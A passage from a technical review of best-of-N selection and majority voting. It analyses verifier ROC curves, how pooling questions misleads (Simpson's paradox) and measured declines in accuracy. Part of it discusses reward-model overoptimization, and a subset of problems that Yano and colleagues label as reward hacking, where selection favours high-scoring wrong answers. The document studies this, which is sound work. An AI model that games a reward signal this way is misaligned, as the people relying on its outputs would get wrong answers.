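Each question in a benchmark has its own base accuracy π and ROC curve, and therefore its own A_N. Benchmark accuracy at a given N is the mean of these A_N values. Dorner and colleagues ran best-of-N on whole benchmarks but left to future work the effect of how π and ROC curves vary across questions.

### What a benchmark average shows

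Part of the theory also applies to test-set averages. If every question's ROC curve is concave, no question's accuracy falls as N grows, so the average can't fall either. Each additional draw also adds less to the average than the one before. So if a benchmark average falls at some N, and the drop isn't sampling noise, at least one question has a non-concave ROC curve.

A rising average tells us much less. Suppose that going from 4 samples to 64 adds 5 percentage points on 90% of the questions and costs 40 points on the other 10%. The average rises by half a point, although one question in ten gets much worse. (Some reward-model data in the next section show a rising average with a falling subset.)

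### A concave pooled curve can hide a fall

Drawing a separate ROC curve for every question takes many graded answers per question. Pooling the answers to all questions into a single curve takes fewer, but the pooled curve also compares answers to different questions, which best-of-N never does.

We can see the problem by pairing the running example with an easy question. Each cell shows the number of answers, with the number of correct ones in parentheses.

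| Score | Running example | Easy question | Pooled | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 (4) | 50 (50) | 60 (54) | 0.90 |
| Middle | 40 (36) | 40 (32) | 80 (68) | 0.85 |
| Low | 50 (10) | 10 (5) | 60 (15) | 0.25 |

Pooled precision rises with the score, so the pooled ROC curve is concave. If we treated the pool as one question, the formula for A_N would give 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.3^N − 0.05 × 0.7^N, which never falls. The actual average does:

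| N | Running example | Easy question | Actual average | Prediction from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.870 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.947 | 0.789 | 0.822 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.987 | 0.836 | 0.883 |
| 8 | 0.612 | 0.999 | 0.806 | 0.897 |
| 16 | 0.493 | 1.000 | 0.746 | 0.900 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

The dent disappears from the pooled curve because 50 of the 60 high-scoring answers belong to the easy question, where they are all correct. Best-of-N returns one answer per question, however many high-scoring answers each question has. When N is large, the selected answers to both questions score high. The answer to the easy question is always correct and the answer to the other question is correct 40% of the time, so the average accuracy is 0.70.

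The prediction from the pool would be right for a strange procedure in which each answer in the batch belongs to its own randomly chosen question. The highest-scoring answer would then usually be one to the easy question, and avoiding the hard question would raise our accuracy.

### A pooled curve below the diagonal can hide an improvement

Pooling can also make a useful verifier look harmful. Here is a second pair of questions:

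| Score | Hard question | Easy question | Pooled | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 (10) | none | 50 (10) | 0.20 |
| Middle | 50 (5) | 50 (45) | 100 (50) | 0.50 |
| Low | none | 50 (40) | 50 (40) | 0.80 |

A verifier might behave like this if it favored long answers and the hard question needed longer ones. The pooled ROC curve runs through (0.40, 0.10) and (0.90, 0.60), well below the diagonal, and its AUROC is 0.275. Based on this curve, we would expect accuracy to fall from 0.50 toward 0.20.

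But within each question, higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.60. Accuracy is 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5^N on the hard question and 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5^N on the easy one, so both improve with every draw. Their average rises from 0.50 at N = 1 toward 0.55.

Both pairs are examples of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups changes or reverses when we combine the groups.

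### Which pairs the AUROC should count

When many questions are pooled, nearly all the correct-wrong pairs used to compute the AUROC are answers to different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied scores based on a language model's confidence in each token it writes. For one such score, 99.05% of the correct-wrong pairs came from different questions. The AUROC was 0.801 for those pairs, 0.583 for pairs from the same question and 0.799 for the whole pool. Best-of-N compares answers to the same question, so the pooled AUROC reflects almost none of the comparisons it makes.

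An extreme case from the same paper has two questions with ten answers each. All the answers to the first question score 1, and nine are correct. All the answers to the second score 0, and one is correct. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. Best-of-N can only choose at random among each question's answers, so its average accuracy stays at 0.5 for every N, although we would expect a rise toward 0.9 from the pooled ROC curve.

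The first extra draw shows exactly what pooling gets wrong. Averaging the earlier formula over questions, we find that the second draw adds

the mean over questions of π(1 − π)(2 × AUROC − 1).

If we grade the same number of answers to every question, the number of correct-wrong pairs for a question is proportional to its π(1 − π). The AUROC over all same-question pairs therefore weights each question correctly, and the second draw helps on average exactly when this AUROC is above 0.5. Averaging the questions' AUROCs with equal weight could give the wrong sign for the average effect, because a question with few mistakes would count as much as one that the generator gets right half the time.

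Even with the correct AUROC, using the average π, written π̄, would overstate the gain, because π̄(1 − π̄) exceeds the average of π(1 − π) by the variance of π across questions. For example, if the generator solves half of the questions on every attempt and never solves the rest, π̄ is 0.5 but no verifier can improve accuracy.

Real benchmarks have a lot of this variation. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the average pass@10 would be 96%. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

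Scores often reflect a question's difficulty more than an answer's correctness. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested four certainty scores with five models. In every combination, the average score for a question ranked questions by difficulty better than individual scores separated correct from wrong answers to the same question. The two tasks use different measures, so this comparison is not exact, but for some combinations the within-question AUROC was near or below 0.5.

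Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found a similar discrepancy between pooled and within-question results using a different score. Qwen2.5-7B answered 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond 64 times each. The score was the gap in log-probability between the option the model chose and its next-best option. When all answers were pooled, 82% of correct answers and 76% of wrong ones had a gap above 10, which means the chosen option was more than 22,000 times as probable as the next-best. Within questions, the difference between correct and wrong answers was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to +2.2, so a more confident answer to the same question was no more likely to be right.

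Within-question measures also seem to be better for choosing a score. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) compared several ways of weighting votes by a model's confidence. Within-question discrimination correctly predicted which methods would work better, while the standard between-question measures were less useful.

(Information about the question does have its uses. It can help decide how many answers to draw, or when to give no answer at all.)

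### The gap on software tasks, and a correction

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured the effect of pooling on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. It used 22 attempts by the same coding agent at each of 492 issues. A language model scored each proposed fix without running it. The AUROC was 0.75 within issues and 0.79 when attempts from all issues were pooled. An issue's mean score correlated at 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it.

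The correlation alone doesn't show that the verifier is more lenient on easy issues. Even a verifier that applied the same standards to every issue would give easy issues higher mean scores, because more of their fixes are correct. The gap in AUROC is better evidence, because there would be no gap if the score distribution for correct fixes were the same on every issue and so were the distribution for wrong fixes.

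The paper corrects for leniency by estimating a separate shift in scores for each issue:

1. Convert each score s, a probability between 0 and 1, to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which can take any value.
2. Model the logit as the sum of three parts: a mean that depends on whether the fix is correct, a shift shared by all fixes for the issue, and a residual.
3. Assume that the shifts follow a normal distribution and estimate its spread with expectation-maximization, a standard iterative method. Keep the residuals' observed distribution.
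4. Combine the shifted score distributions with an estimate of each issue's π, sort the scores into 20 bins, and compute best-of-N accuracy from the formula for discrete scores.

A shift that applies equally to correct and wrong fixes doesn't change their order. Under the model, every issue therefore has the same ROC curve, apart from small effects of the binning, and only π varies. The model can correct for a verifier that is lenient on easy issues, but it can't represent our first pair of questions, where only one curve has a dent.

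The correction removed only part of the error. When six attempts per issue were used to predict accuracy for up to 16, the pooled method was off by an average of 4.5 percentage points before the correction and 3.3 after it. At N = 16, its overestimate shrank from 5.3 points to 2.4. Two simpler methods had smaller average errors. Estimating each issue separately from its own six attempts gave an error of 2.1 points, and extending the early trend with a power law gave 1.6.

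The corrected forecast also depended heavily on the highest scores. Replacing the observed residuals with a normal distribution turned the 2.4-point overestimate at N = 16 into a 7.4-point underestimate.

Pooling caused a larger error in a related experiment on GPQA. Each verdict came from a judge picked at random from eight language models. With 64 candidate answers per question, using the majority of nine such verdicts instead of a single one raised accuracy by 4.8 points. The forecast based on pooled true and false positive rates was 10.0 points. Both rates varied with question difficulty, but the pooled rates did not reflect this. Applying the formula to each calibration question's own answers and verdicts, then averaging the results, gave a forecast of 4.6 points.

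For best-of-N, we can likewise estimate A_N for each question and average the results. If we use the earlier method that averages over batches of different answers, the estimates and their average are unbiased for N up to the number of graded answers per question. With many questions, a few answers to each can give a good benchmark average, but they are too few to tell whether accuracy on a particular question falls as N grows.

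### Majority voting can fall without a bad verifier

The guarantee doesn't cover majority voting, also called self-consistency, because an answer's vote count changes with N.

With two possible answers, we can calculate the effect exactly. Going from 2m − 1 votes to 2m + 1 changes accuracy by

"2m − 1 choose m" × (π(1 − π))^m × (2π − 1).

Two more votes can change the result only if the correct answer leads or trails by one. If it trails, both new votes must be correct, and if it leads, both must be wrong. Accuracy therefore rises toward 1 if π is above 0.5 and falls toward 0 if π is below 0.5.

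Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that a mix of easy and hard questions is enough to make average voting accuracy rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. They observed this with GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions and on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark. For one hard AVeriTeC claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, so adding votes made the wrong verdict more likely to win.

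Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives an example where each question has two possible answers. The model is right 90% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Average accuracy under majority voting is 0.750 with one vote, 0.786 with three, 0.789 with five and 0.785 with seven, then falls toward 0.70 as more votes are added. Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly and soon has little room to improve, while accuracy on the hard ones falls slowly because they are closer to an even split.

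A formula by Chen and colleagues puts the best number of votes for this mix at 4.6, close to the actual best of five. (Their theorem on which mixes make accuracy rise or fall has its conditions the wrong way round as printed, and would predict a steady rise here.)

Liu also shows that the average can change direction infinitely often if the questions have infinitely many different values of π. With three or more possible answers, π alone no longer determines the outcome. When π = 0.4, for example, accuracy falls toward 0 if all the wrong votes go to one answer, but rises toward 1 if they split evenly between two.

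Voting generally settles on the most common answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude in *When More Sampling Hurts* that benchmark accuracy approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. On the other questions, accuracy falls toward 0, even as pass@N rises toward 1 if the model sometimes answers correctly. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that this fall is exponentially fast.

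Average accuracy can rise even when voting lowers accuracy on most questions. In Bahuguna's GPQA Diamond experiment, voting over 64 answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 0.342 to 0.369 but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 0.273 to 0.313 while accuracy fell on 65.7% of them. These were small models on a hard benchmark, and Llama-3-8B was barely better than guessing. With only 64 answers per question, some questions with close votes could also have been wrongly counted among those where accuracy fell, or wrongly left out.

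Differences in π between questions can't by themselves make average best-of-N accuracy fall as N grows. If the average falls, at least one question must have a non-concave ROC curve. But the average can rise and then fall even if accuracy doesn't do so on any single question. Suppose the verifier is a set of tests. On one question, half of the answers pass, and an answer is correct 90% of the time if it passes and 50% if it fails. On another, 5% pass, and an answer is correct only 20% of the time if it passes but 60% if it fails. As N grows, accuracy always rises on the first question and always falls on the second, while the average rises from 0.64 at N = 1 to 0.70 at N = 4 and then falls toward 0.55.

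## Measurements on language models and reward models

Researchers saw best-of-N accuracy fall before anyone had linked the decline to the ROC curve. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K benchmark and trained a verifier to rank a language model's answers to its problems. Accuracy rose as the number of answers per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to larger searches finding more wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly.

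Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied graded quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller proxy reward models, trained on its labels, selected the answers. As selection by a proxy became stronger, the gold score could rise and then fall. The N at which it began to fall depended on the proxy's size.

Dorner and colleagues proved that, when answers are either right or wrong, wrong answers that the verifier scores highly make accuracy fall as N grows only if the ROC curve is non-concave. So if the fall that Cobbe and colleagues saw was not noise, at least one problem had a non-concave ROC curve.

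### A direct test of the formula

Dorner and colleagues tested their accuracy formula on a few GSM8K questions. They ran the small model Qwen3-1.7B on the whole test set and took the first questions it got wrong, so the sample is weighted toward questions where selection can affect accuracy. For each question, a Qwen3 or Llama model wrote 1,000 answers. A verifier, also a Qwen3 or Llama model, then reasoned step by step about each answer and scored it from 0 to 10.

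Dorner and colleagues estimated π and the ROC curve from these scored answers, then used the integral formula to predict accuracy. The predictions closely matched simulated best-of-N runs on every question. For one Llama verifier, the mismatch was visible in relative terms but stayed below one percentage point.

This agreement checks the algebra and the treatment of ties, but it doesn't show how well the formula predicts accuracy on fresh answers, because the simulated batches came from the same 1,000 answers as the ROC curve. When we draw batches with replacement from a fixed pool, the formula is exact for that pool, so the two numbers can differ only because of simulation noise. Predictions for fresh answers would be less precise even at N = 1, because the estimate of π from 1,000 graded answers has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points when π = 0.5.

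On question 58, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for the different verifiers up to N = 3 and then diverged. The gain from the second draw depends only on π and the AUROC, so the verifiers must have had nearly equal AUROCs on this question. Their ROC curves had different slopes near the origin, which matter only at larger N.

The partly non-concave curve of Llama-3.2-3B comes from question 2, where the model gave each of its own answers a single score. Dorner and colleagues don't report that accuracy fell on that question, and the non-concave part may have been harmless.

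They also ran best-of-N on all of GSM8K and MATH-500, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave the same accuracy at small N, even though one is eight times the size of the other. Their accuracy differed only at larger N.

Dorner and colleagues report no decline on either benchmark, but a small one would be hard to detect because, at an accuracy of 0.8 on MATH-500, a 90% confidence interval extends about 3 percentage points in each direction.

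### Reward scores for 29 million answers

Yano and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, using the answers released with *Large Language Monkeys*, which include 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The problems cover school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored the answers: four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. All six ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

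For every combination, Yano and colleagues compared the scores of correct and wrong answers. Correct answers had the higher mean in 88.9% of cases. In 70.8% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean and wrong answers had the larger variance. For Gaussian scores, this is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall. Subtracting their published percentages gives the other two patterns in this table:

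| Higher mean | Larger variance | Share of cases | Accuracy if scores were Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 70.8% | Rises, then falls toward 0 |
| Correct | Correct | 18.1% | Rises toward 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | 1.4% | Falls, then rises toward 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9.7% | Falls toward 0 |

Taken literally, the table implies that accuracy eventually approaches 0 in about 80% of cases. The paper doesn't specify which reward model these percentages come from, or whether they combine all six, which matters because the reward models differ. Yano and colleagues also give score statistics for three dataset-generator pairs. Scores for wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and both exceptions involved the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B.

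The variance is also a poor guide to the top of the score range, because it counts unusually low scores as much as unusually high ones, while best-of-N with a large batch uses only the high ones. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail on the low end than on the high end. Much of the extra variance may therefore come from terrible answers with very low scores, which best-of-N would almost never return.

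A made-up verifier shows how misleading this can be. It gives scores of 0, 8 and 10, and half of all answers are correct:

| Score | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Local precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 20% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 40% | 30% | 0.57 |
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 0.17 |

Correct answers have a mean score of 8.2 and a variance of 8.4, while wrong answers have a mean of 4.4 and a variance of 19.8. Local precision rises with the score, so the ROC curve is concave and accuracy never falls as N grows. The means and variances place the verifier in the first row of the previous table, and the Gaussian turnover scale would incorrectly predict that accuracy starts to fall near N = 19. Wrong answers have the larger variance only because half of them score 0.

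Real scores don't always have this shape. On MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B, a much weaker generator, the scores of wrong answers were skewed toward the high end for four of the six reward models. A long tail of highly rated wrong answers is more plausible in those cases. But these statistics describe whole datasets, and mixing easy and hard problems can produce a skew that the individual problems don't have.

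Yano and colleagues also used the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the scores for the MATH and Pythia-12B problems could have come from standard distributions. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, a Gaussian passed on 45% of the problems for correct answers and 23% for wrong ones. A skewed Gaussian passed on 65% and 43%, respectively. For the 8B model in the same series, the ordinary Gaussian passed on 9% of the problems for wrong answers.

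Even a pass is weak evidence about the best answer in a batch of 1,000. That answer normally comes from the top few tenths of a percent of the scores, where a distribution can be badly wrong even if it fits the other 99% well. The 70.8% figure is best read as the share of cases in which a fall is worth checking for, not as a measured rate of decline.

### A rising average and a falling subset

Yano and colleagues also measured best-of-N accuracy directly. For each N, they drew N of the 10,000 answers, selected the highest-scoring one, and repeated this 1,000 times. The next table gives accuracy over all problems and over a subset they label as reward hacking.

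| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 8,192 | Subset, N = 32 | Subset, highest | Subset, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 0.326 | 0.373 | 0.158 | 0.163 at N = 256 | 0.037 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 0.331 | 0.375 | 0.252 | 0.261 at N = 512 | 0.179 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.157 | 0.162 at N = 256 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 0.315 | 0.343 | 0.190 | 0.190 at N = 32 | 0.057 |

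Over all problems, accuracy rose at every doubling of N from 32 to 8,192 for all four reward models, including at batch sizes far larger than most people would use. The gains were small for the amount of extra sampling. With the 1.7B model, 256 times as many answers added less than 5 percentage points.

The results on the subset look much worse. With the 1.7B model, accuracy fell from 0.158 to 0.037, mostly after N = 2,048. Yano and colleagues describe the subset only as the cases where reward hacking occurs and don't explain how they identified them. If they chose problems because accuracy had fallen by the end of the range, some decline would appear even if the reward model did no harm.

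Estimates for very large batches depend on the few answers at the top of the pool. For a large pool of n answers, the estimate of A_N has about as much sampling error as a plain average of 2n/N − 1 graded answers. With a pool of 10,000, this is 77 answers at N = 256, about 19 at N = 1,024, and only 1.4 at N = 8,192.

Averaging over thousands of problems cancels most of this noise, so we can trust the figures for the full set. Selecting problems by how their curves end biases the results, because the noise affects which problems we select.

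To see how large the bias can be, we take a verifier whose scores are unrelated to correctness and a generator with π = 0.16. True best-of-N accuracy is then 0.16 for every N, but the highest-scoring answer is wrong in 84% of pools. If we keep only those pools, best-of-N fails whenever the batch contains the top answer and otherwise succeeds about 16% of the time, so measured accuracy is 0.16 × (1 − N/10,000).

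| N | Subset, Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | Unrelated scores, top answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| 256 | 0.163 | 0.156 |
| 1,024 | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| 2,048 | 0.133 | 0.127 |
| 4,096 | 0.103 | 0.094 |
| 8,192 | 0.037 | 0.029 |

The two columns are very similar, although in the second one extra draws do no harm and the whole decline comes from how we chose the pools. A fall from 0.158 to 0.037 is therefore compatible with a reward model that is merely uninformative on these problems, though the match doesn't prove that the subset was chosen this way.

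The 8B Skywork model's figures follow much the same pattern. RM-RB2's figures fall slightly faster at first, reaching 0.174 at N = 512, where selection alone would give 0.181. Selection alone does not explain the 4B model's figures. If the top answer were wrong on every problem in its subset, best-of-N could reach an accuracy of 0.179 at N = 8,192 only by being right almost every time the top answer was missing from the sample.

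A fairer test would split each pool in half, use one half to pick the problems where accuracy seems to fall, and measure accuracy on the other half. A decline that also appeared in the second half would be real. Each half would still have about 5,000 answers per problem, enough to study batches of a few hundred.

Real declines on some problems remain likely. It would be remarkable if a reward model gave its highest scores to the most reliable answers on all 2,878 combinations, and Gui and colleagues saw average accuracy decline when they hid the questions from a reward model. But we can't determine from Yano and colleagues' figures how common or how large such declines are.

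### Mathematics, science questions and software agents

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured top-score selection with a stronger verifier. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered each question 100 times, and Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into a single score, ranked the answers. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time for N between 4 and 64, compared with about 81% for an answer chosen from those that a language model judge had accepted.

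The order was reversed on GPQA's science questions, where the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge. A verifier that works well on mathematics can therefore work poorly on another subject, as we would expect if its ROC curve changes with the question. The comparison doesn't show that Weaver's curves on GPQA are non-concave, because the judge and Weaver are different verifiers, and a concave but nearly straight curve would also lead to disappointing accuracy.

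The paper reports results for software agents up to N = 16 on SWE-bench Verified, where a single attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues. It compared top-score selection with rules that accept any fix scoring above a fixed threshold and count an issue as failed if no fix qualifies. The best of the three thresholds tested (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) trailed top-score selection by 1.8 points at N = 1 and 4.4 points at N = 16.

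These gaps imply that extra attempts helped, because the accuracy of a threshold rule of this kind can't fall as N grows. Top-score selection must therefore have gained at least 4.4 − 1.8 = 2.6 points between N = 1 and N = 16, and resolved at least 35.1% of the issues at N = 16. These figures are again averages, and the gain may not have been steady. With only 22 attempts per issue, the accuracy estimate for a single issue at N = 16 depends almost entirely on its one or two highest-scoring fixes.

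### When tests check the code

For programming problems, we can sometimes rule out a decline in A_N without measuring it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems. The verifier was each problem's public tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the public and hidden tests.

A correct program therefore always passes the verifier, so T = 1. The ROC curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (F, 1) and then stays flat, which makes it concave for any F. More samples can't reduce accuracy on any of these problems, however many wrong programs pass. The same holds whenever the verifier runs a subset of the tests that define correctness, as long as the tests give the same result each time.

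On most CodeContests problems, no wrong program passed the public tests. If the generator ever solves such a problem, accuracy on it approaches 1 as N grows. On a minority of problems, many wrong programs passed, which limits accuracy but does not make it fall as N grows.

The limit can become tighter as generators improve. The paper also used the original tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, as a verifier and the stricter HumanEval+ tests to decide correctness. The share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. If half of the programs are correct and all of those pass, the first rate would allow best-of-N to reach 0.985, while the second would stop it at 0.763. (Stronger generators also have a higher π, which works in the other direction.)

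For reward models, a similar effect was mostly a shift in scores. On MATH-500, 16 of 19 reward models let more wrong answers through a fixed threshold when the answers came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rather than from the 8B model. The paper then set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models, about what we would expect by chance.

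Raising all the scores for a question equally doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks, so the second comparison is the relevant one. The result is mildly encouraging for people who keep their reward model when they upgrade the generator. But it covers only one point on the ROC curve, at T = 0.9, while accuracy in large batches depends on the other end of the curve. It also combines answers to different questions.

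### A verifier that reads the whole batch

In all of these experiments the verifier scored each answer separately. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, instead trained a small verifier that reads the generator's internal representations of all N answers before scoring any of them. On problems from the AMC12 mathematics competition, its best-of-64 accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 55.2% for the best verifier that scored answers separately, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The advantage was clear and consistent only at N = 16 and above.

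Kim and colleagues also checked calibration, meaning whether answers given a 70% chance of being correct are correct 70% of the time. On the answers it selected from batches of 64, the new verifier was better calibrated than those that scored answers separately. If answers are scored separately and each score equals the probability of being correct, local precision rises with the score, so a verifier calibrated this way on every question would have a concave ROC curve on every question. But Kim and colleagues measured calibration over whole benchmarks, and a verifier can be well calibrated on average while ranking the answers to a particular question badly.

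The concavity theorem doesn't cover this verifier, because an answer's score depends on the rest of the batch and Kim and colleagues trained a separate version for each batch size. If each score were the exact probability that the answer is correct given the whole batch, an extra answer couldn't lower expected accuracy, because the verifier could still pick the best answer from the smaller batch. A trained verifier only approximates those probabilities, so we have to measure whether a larger batch helps.

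## Whether results at small N reveal a later fall

If best-of-N accuracy on a question rises steadily up to N = 16, we can infer very little about accuracy at N = 1,000. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for any verifier whose accuracy approaches a limit below 1, any batch size n and any tolerance ε, there are two other verifiers whose accuracy stays within ε of the first one's for every N up to n. As N grows further, the accuracy of one tends to 0 and the accuracy of the other tends to 1.

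### A rare fault at the top of the score range

We build the failing verifier by moving the highest-scoring wrong answers, a share δ of all wrong answers, above every correct answer. The new ROC curve runs along the bottom of the plot until F = δ, then jumps up to the old curve and follows it. Its slope at the origin is 0, so accuracy tends to 0 as N grows.

At small N, the change hardly matters. In the integral formula, ψ changes only where F is at most δ, and it stays between 0 and 1 there. The integral therefore moves by at most δ, and A_N by at most (1 − π)Nδ. We can also see this by counting. Each draw has probability (1 − π)δ of being one of the moved answers, and a batch without any of them gives the same result as before. Choosing δ = ε/((1 − π)n) keeps the change within ε up to N = n. (The printed proof leaves out the ε.)

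The verifier that succeeds is similar. Its simplest version moves a share δ of the correct answers above all other answers, which changes A_N by at most πNδ.

With π = 0.5 and n = 16, moving a share of δ = 1/800 changes accuracy by at most 0.5 × 16/800 = 0.01, or one percentage point. The table shows both changes applied to the pass/fail tests from earlier sections, with the moved answers given a new top score.

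| N | Original tests | 1 wrong answer in 800 on top | 1 correct answer in 800 on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.728 | 0.726 | 0.728 |
| 16 | 0.760 | 0.753 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.760 | 0.715 | 0.774 |
| 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.407 | 0.871 |
| 10,000 | 0.760 | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Limit | 0.760 | 0 | 1 |

The AUROC doesn't help either, because the wrong answers on top lower it only from 0.76 to 0.7595.

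### How many answers it takes to find the fault

Measuring accuracy is a very inefficient way to find such a fault, because reliably telling an accuracy of 0.753 from one of 0.760 would take over 30,000 independent batches of 16 answers. Grading individual answers and looking for wrong ones with the top score takes much less work.

Seeing even one of the moved wrong answers takes a large sample. The probability that m wrong answers include none of them is (799/800)^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 2,396. A 95% chance of seeing at least one therefore requires about 2,400 scored wrong answers, or about 4,800 answers to a single question at π = 0.5. In general, finding a fault that changes accuracy by at most ε up to N = n takes about 3n/ε answers, whatever π is.

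If a sample of 1,000 graded answers contains no wrong answer with the top score, we can be 95% confident that such answers make up less than 0.3% of the total. But a share of 0.3% would be enough to halve accuracy by about N = 230. Finding one such answer doesn't prove that accuracy will collapse, because correct answers may also reach the top score.

Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for graded quality. If two verifiers differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of answers, best-of-N gives nearly the same quality with both until N is around 1/δ. They conclude that no finite pool of graded answers can certify that quality keeps rising once N exceeds the size of the pool.

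### What a concave curve would guarantee

If we know that the ROC curve is concave, we can rule out the verifier that fails at larger N, because accuracy then never falls as N grows. The accuracy observed at N = 16 is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy at every larger N.

If we knew the accuracies exactly, we could raise this floor. With a concave curve, the gain from another draw is a sum of positive terms, each of which shrinks by its own constant factor with every draw. The slower-shrinking terms make up a growing share of the sum, so the ratio of each gain to the previous one never falls. In the re-ranked example, the second draw adds 0.170 and the third adds 0.097, a ratio of 0.57. Because that ratio cannot fall, later draws add at least another 0.129 in total, so the limit is at least 0.896. The true limit is 0.9. Measured gains are rarely precise enough for this calculation.

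Concavity doesn't provide a useful upper limit on accuracy at large N. The verifier in the last column of the table has a concave ROC curve, and its accuracy tends to 1 even though it is only 0.2 percentage points above the original at N = 16. Dorner and colleagues prove the general case with the hinges from their monotonicity proof. They move the hinge at x = 1 slightly below 1 and adjust another hinge to compensate. The part of the error that was permanent then shrinks by a tiny fraction with each draw, so the change is invisible at small N, but that part tends to 0 as N grows.

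Rejection sampling has the same problem. Even if we know its accuracy for every threshold up to some average number of draws, stricter thresholds could still take it to 0 or 1. If the ROC curve is concave and accuracy is still rising, the lowest possible limit is the last accuracy observed. Accuracy stays at that value if the unseen part of the curve is a straight line to the origin.

### Reasons to assume concavity in advance

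Some verifiers, such as a set of tests that every correct program must pass, have a concave ROC curve by design. For other pass/fail verifiers, we only need to check that they are no worse than chance, which usually takes a modest number of graded answers. This check is enough because there is no score above a pass at which a rare fault could go unnoticed.

For a reward model with fine-grained scores, we need an argument about its errors. It would be enough for the errors to be independent log-concave noise, but this is hard to assume because wrong answers' scores vary more than correct answers' scores in the data of Yano and colleagues.

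Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above s against s. If the noise is independent of quality, the slope at high scores shows whether the noise has a light or heavy tail. But they show that a small heavy-tailed component can leave the observed accuracy curve almost unchanged and still eventually bring accuracy back to π. The plot can also miss such a component if it is rare enough.

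The data for testing concavity are scarcest at the top of the score range, where they matter most. A pool of 1,000 graded answers has about 16 in the top 1/N for N = 64, but only one for N = 1,000. To have 100 in that top fraction, we would need to grade 100,000 answers to the same question.

Pooling many questions gives us more data but can hide a dent in the ROC curve for a single question. We also have reliable grades mostly for benchmark questions whose answers we know. For a new question, we usually have only the scores.

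### Stopping based on the shape of the scores

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no grades. It works on one question at a time:

1. Draw and score at least 32 answers.
2. Fit a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to the scores.
3. Treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
4. If the lower-mean component has the larger variance, compute the turnover scale, which estimates when the top wrong score catches up with the top correct one.
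5. If the number of answers drawn has reached that scale, stop and return the highest-scoring answer so far. Otherwise, draw another answer and repeat from step 2, up to the planned budget.

The minimum n is 32 because the approximation for the highest of n Gaussian scores is unreliable for small n. Even at n = 32, it is off by 3% to 4% on average.

The rule avoids the impossibility result by assuming a shape for the unobserved part of the score distribution. An answer that occurs once in 1,600 samples, as in the table above, would almost never be among the first 32 scored.

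Even if the scores are exactly Gaussian and the fit is perfect, the rule can stop well after accuracy has peaked. In the first of our two earlier Gaussian examples, accuracy peaks at N = 5, but the rule can't stop before N = 32. In the second, accuracy peaks near N = 30, but the rule doesn't stop until about N = 3,000.

The next table gives the published results for a planned budget of 8,192 answers. The subset consists of the questions Yano and colleagues labeled as reward hacking.

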